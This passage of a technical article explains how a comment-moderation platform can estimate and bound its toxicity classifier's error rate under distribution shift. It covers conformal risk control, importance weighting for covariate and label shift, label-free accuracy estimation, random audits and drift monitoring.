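The conformal method allows more errors because its guarantee is weaker. The 3.5% is an average over all the labelled samples the platform might have drawn, so a platform with an unlucky sample can end up above it. When Angelopoulos and colleagues used the method to outline polyps in medical images, they aimed to miss at most 10% of each polyp on average. The missed share averaged 9.87% over 1,000 random splits, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so nearly half of the splits probably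 exceeded 10%.

The binomial bound assumes that labelled and new comments are independent draws from the same distribution. Conformal risk control needs only exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the labelled comments and the new one is equally likely (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024). Last month's labelled comments and this month's traffic meet neither condition if the mix of comments or the rules have changed.

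A small shift can raise the expected loss only slightly, because the platform fixes λ before the new comment arrives. The increase is at most B times the total variation distance between the old and new data, including their labels. If 5% of the data has been replaced, a 3.5% guarantee on generalised risk becomes 8.5%. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a much looser limit, which adds up the distances for all n labelled comments. With 1,000 comments, their limit allows any possible loss even if only 0.1% of the data has changed.

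### Weighting old labels to match new comments

Under covariate shift, old labels are still correct but come in the wrong proportions. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) corrects this by giving each labelled item a weight,

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x),

which is how much more common such items are in the new data.

Take the score level that held plain insults and coded abuse, where the share of coded abuse rose from 10% to 60%. In a sample of 1,000 old comments from that level, the classifier was wrong on 45 of 900 plain insults and 50 of 100 coded ones. Plain insults get a weight of 0.40/0.90 = 0.44, and coded abuse gets 0.60/0.10 = 6. The weighted error rate is

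(45 × 0.44 + 50 × 6) / (900 × 0.44 + 100 × 6) = 0.32,

which is the true rate after the shift. The platform learned it without labelling a single new comment.

The estimate is less precise than one from 1,000 new labels, because it depends mostly on the 100 coded comments. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) describes a common rule of thumb for the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which is about 265 here.

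Worst-case guarantees can discount the labelled sample even more than the rule of thumb does. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which one small group has a weight of about 21 and everything else has a weight of about 0.99, which implies that the group grew from 0.05% of the data to about 1%. Some bounds then count the labelled sample as 21 times smaller, while the rule of thumb would count it as only about a sixth smaller.

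Angelopoulos and colleagues also put weights into conformal risk control. For a new comment x, the system picks the smallest λ for which

[Σ w(x_i) L_i(λ) + w(x) B] / [Σ w(x_i) + w(x)] ≤ r.

The threshold now depends on the comment. If the old weights total 1,000, B is 1 and the target is 3.5%, a comment with a weight above 36 fails the condition even if the classifier made no errors on the labelled data. The system then uses its strictest setting and sends the comment to a person.

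In practice the platform has to estimate the weights. It can train a second classifier on equal numbers of old and new comments to estimate the probability q that a comment is new. This classifier doesn't need toxicity labels. The weight is then q / (1 − q), so a comment with q = 0.75 gets a weight of 3. The weight is 99 at q = 0.990 and 199 at q = 0.995, so an error of 0.005 in q can roughly double a comment's influence.

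Weighting also requires overlap between the labelled data and the new data. *KMM-CP* (2026) notes that the guarantee covers only new inputs of kinds that the labelled data could contain. If the old data had no football comments, we can't learn how the classifier handles match-day sarcasm by reweighting gardening comments, so people have to label some football comments first.

### Correcting for a change in class frequencies

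Under label shift, the weights depend on the label instead: p_new(y) / p_old(y). The platform can estimate the new share of toxic comments from how often the classifier flags something. Suppose that in testing, 10% of comments were toxic, and the classifier flagged 80% of toxic comments and 2% of harmless ones. It now flags 2.78% of all comments. If π is the new share of toxic comments, then

0.80π + 0.02(1 − π) = 0.0278,

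so π is 1%. Labelled toxic comments get a weight of 0.01/0.10 = 0.1, and harmless ones get 0.99/0.90 = 1.1. The platform can use the same estimate to correct each comment's odds and move the review band.

The calculation is sensitive to small changes in the classifier's behaviour. If the classifier now flags 2.5% of harmless comments instead of 2%, the true share of toxic comments is only 0.36%. A new topic with rougher language could easily cause that increase.

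Correcting class frequencies may also fix only part of the problem. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* reports that on retinal scans, this correction closed about 40% of the gap between the networks' accuracy and how consistently they kept their answers, and the rest had other causes.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

A platform often does not know which kind of shift it faces, and unlabelled comments may not reveal it. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that no method can always estimate accuracy from unlabelled new data without assumptions about the shift or the classifier.

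In the example above, suppose the classifier flags any comment that contains a word from a list, and the share of flagged comments falls from 9.8% to 2.78%. Two explanations fit the unlabelled data exactly. Toxic comments may have become rarer, which is label shift. Or people may be using the listed words less, while comments with those words and comments without them are each as likely to be toxic as before, which is covariate shift.

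| Per 100,000 comments | If label shift | If covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,780 | 2,780 |
| Harmless comments flagged | 1,980 | about 510 |
| Toxic comments missed | 200 | about 2,160 |

The platform should review its removals if the change is label shift, but look for abuse that it left up if the change is covariate shift. Labelling 100 flagged comments would probably show which shift has occurred, since about 71 of the flags would be wrong under label shift and about 18 under covariate shift.

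Garg and colleagues propose a method that works when a particular assumption holds. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) has two steps:

1. On labelled old data, find the confidence threshold t below which the share of items equals the error rate. If 4% of decisions are wrong, 4% of items should fall below t.
2. On unlabelled new data, report the share of items below t as the estimated error rate.

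Some decisions below t are correct and some above it are wrong. In the old data there are equally many of each, and ATC assumes that this stays true after the shift. The assumption fails if the classifier confidently leaves up items containing a newly banned phrase, because these add errors above t without changing ATC's estimate.

ATC was usually more accurate than the alternatives. On Amazon reviews, its estimate was off by an average of 1.6 percentage points. On CivilComments, it was off by 7.1 points, while the average of the classifier's stated confidence was off by about 11. An error of 7 points is too large for the example platform, where the shift raised the error rate from 4% to 10%.

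Errors were larger when the test data contained new kinds of item. On one set of animal photographs, the average error was 4.2 points when the test images showed the same kinds of animal as the training data, and 11.4 points when they showed new kinds within the same broad classes. Garg and colleagues also found, in a simple artificial problem, that ATC can overestimate accuracy if the reliable feature takes a narrower range of values in the new data.

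### Auditing decisions that nobody reviews

All the methods so far need labels from a representative sample of the automatic decisions. A review queue does not supply these labels if people see only uncertain comments. On the example platform, the 40% error rate in the queue cannot be used to estimate the error rate among the 98,000 comments outside it.

The 500 daily comments with the newly banned phrase never reach a moderator, so the review records look normal. If the platform retrains the classifier on reviewed comments, the training data will include none of these comments, and the new version will probably make the same errors. Weighting the reviewed comments cannot help, because comments like these had no chance of being reviewed.

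Appeals and user reports fill some of the gap. But people mostly appeal when a platform removes their comments, and abuse may go unreported in a group where everyone approves of it.

A random audit gives every automatic decision a known chance of review. If auditors check m decisions and find no errors, the binomial bound simplifies to

(1 − b)^m = δ.

For 1,000 decisions and 95% confidence, b = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000), or about 0.3%, which still allows about 3,000 errors in every million automatic decisions.

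| Audited decisions, no errors found | 95% upper bound | Errors still possible per million | Cost at $0.20 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | about 30,000 | $20 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | about 3,000 | $200 |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | about 300 | $2,000 |

Auditors' own mistakes limit how low the measured error rate can go. An auditor who wrongly disagrees with 1% of correct decisions will report about ten errors in 1,000 decisions even if all of them are correct.

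Detecting a large shift takes fewer audits than proving that errors are rare. Suppose the example platform uses 100 of its 2,000 daily reviews to audit randomly chosen automatic decisions. Before the shift, 3.3% of automatic decisions are wrong, so auditors find about three errors a day. After it, 9.8% are wrong and they find about ten. An alarm set at eight or more errors would go off on about one day in 60 when there is no shift, and would detect the shift on its first day about 77% of the time.

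The 100 reviews used for the audit would otherwise have gone to the end of the uncertainty queue, where they might have caught up to 40 errors a day. The platform gives up some corrections to find out whether its error rate has changed.

The same audit would take a long time to reveal the errors caused by the banned phrase, which add only half a percentage point to the error rate. A targeted sample is much faster. If auditors read ten comments containing the phrase on the day the rule changes, all ten will show the problem. Random audits are still necessary for changes that nobody has thought to look for.

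### Monitoring and updating a toxicity classifier

In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested several monitors for shifts in toxic comments. In one test, they trained a small language model on earlier comments from Civil Comments and applied it to comments from 2017. In the other, they trained it on the Jigsaw toxicity data and applied it to DynaHate, a collection of hate speech written to fool classifiers. The table shows the change each monitor measured, with the alarm level in brackets.

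| Monitor | Needs human labels | Civil Comments | DynaHate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in wording (0.30) | no | 0.078 | 0.280 |
| Rise in average entropy (0.03) | no | 0.007 | 0.219, alarm |
| Rise in average toxicity probability (0.03) | no | −0.001 | 0.141, alarm |
| Rise in share of identity attacks (0.005) | yes | 0.033, alarm | not available |
| Rise in share of toxic comments missed (0.005) | yes | 0.012, alarm | 0.131, alarm |

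On Civil Comments, only the monitors that used human labels raised an alarm. The share of all comments that were toxic and missed by the classifier rose by 1.2 percentage points, while the classifier's average uncertainty barely changed. On DynaHate, the shift was large enough to detect from the uncertainty scores.

After an alarm, Xin and colleagues updated the classifier on 800 recent labelled comments. They reserved about 60% of the sample for toxic comments the classifier was likely to miss, including attacks on identity groups, 25% for harmless comments it was likely to flag, and 15% for uncertain ones. The results below are averages over three runs, and the false-flag rates were calculated from the reported accuracy and miss rates.

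| Test | Toxic comments found | Harmless comments flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 84.5% → 87.8% | 21.5% → 21.1% | 81.5% → 83.3% |
| DynaHate | 71.1% → 85.2% | 63% → 71% | 55.7% → 60.1% |

The update helped modestly on Civil Comments. On DynaHate, the classifier found more hate speech partly because it flagged more comments of all kinds, hateful or not. About 55% of the DynaHate test comments were toxic, so flagging every comment would have caught all the toxic ones with an accuracy of about 55%.

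Some of the improvement may also come from the threshold rather than the training. Xin and colleagues chose the updated classifier's threshold on labelled comments from the new data, aiming to find 85% of toxic ones, while the original classifier kept a threshold chosen on old data. They did not test the fix that would have taken the least work, which was to give the original classifier a new threshold.

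They report that their selection found more toxic comments than an update on 800 random comments, balanced between toxic and harmless. That comparison is doubtful because the numbers for the random update are inconsistent with the test set used for the other rows. On Civil Comments, the share of toxic comments works out to 33% from the random update's numbers and 50% from the other rows.

The selection method also needs more labels than the 800 it uses. Someone must label a larger pool to find toxic comments with a low toxicity probability, because an uncertainty queue rarely contains them. If missed toxic comments make up 0.5% of traffic, finding 280 of them by random audit would take about 56,000 reviews, or 28 days of the example platform's entire review capacity.
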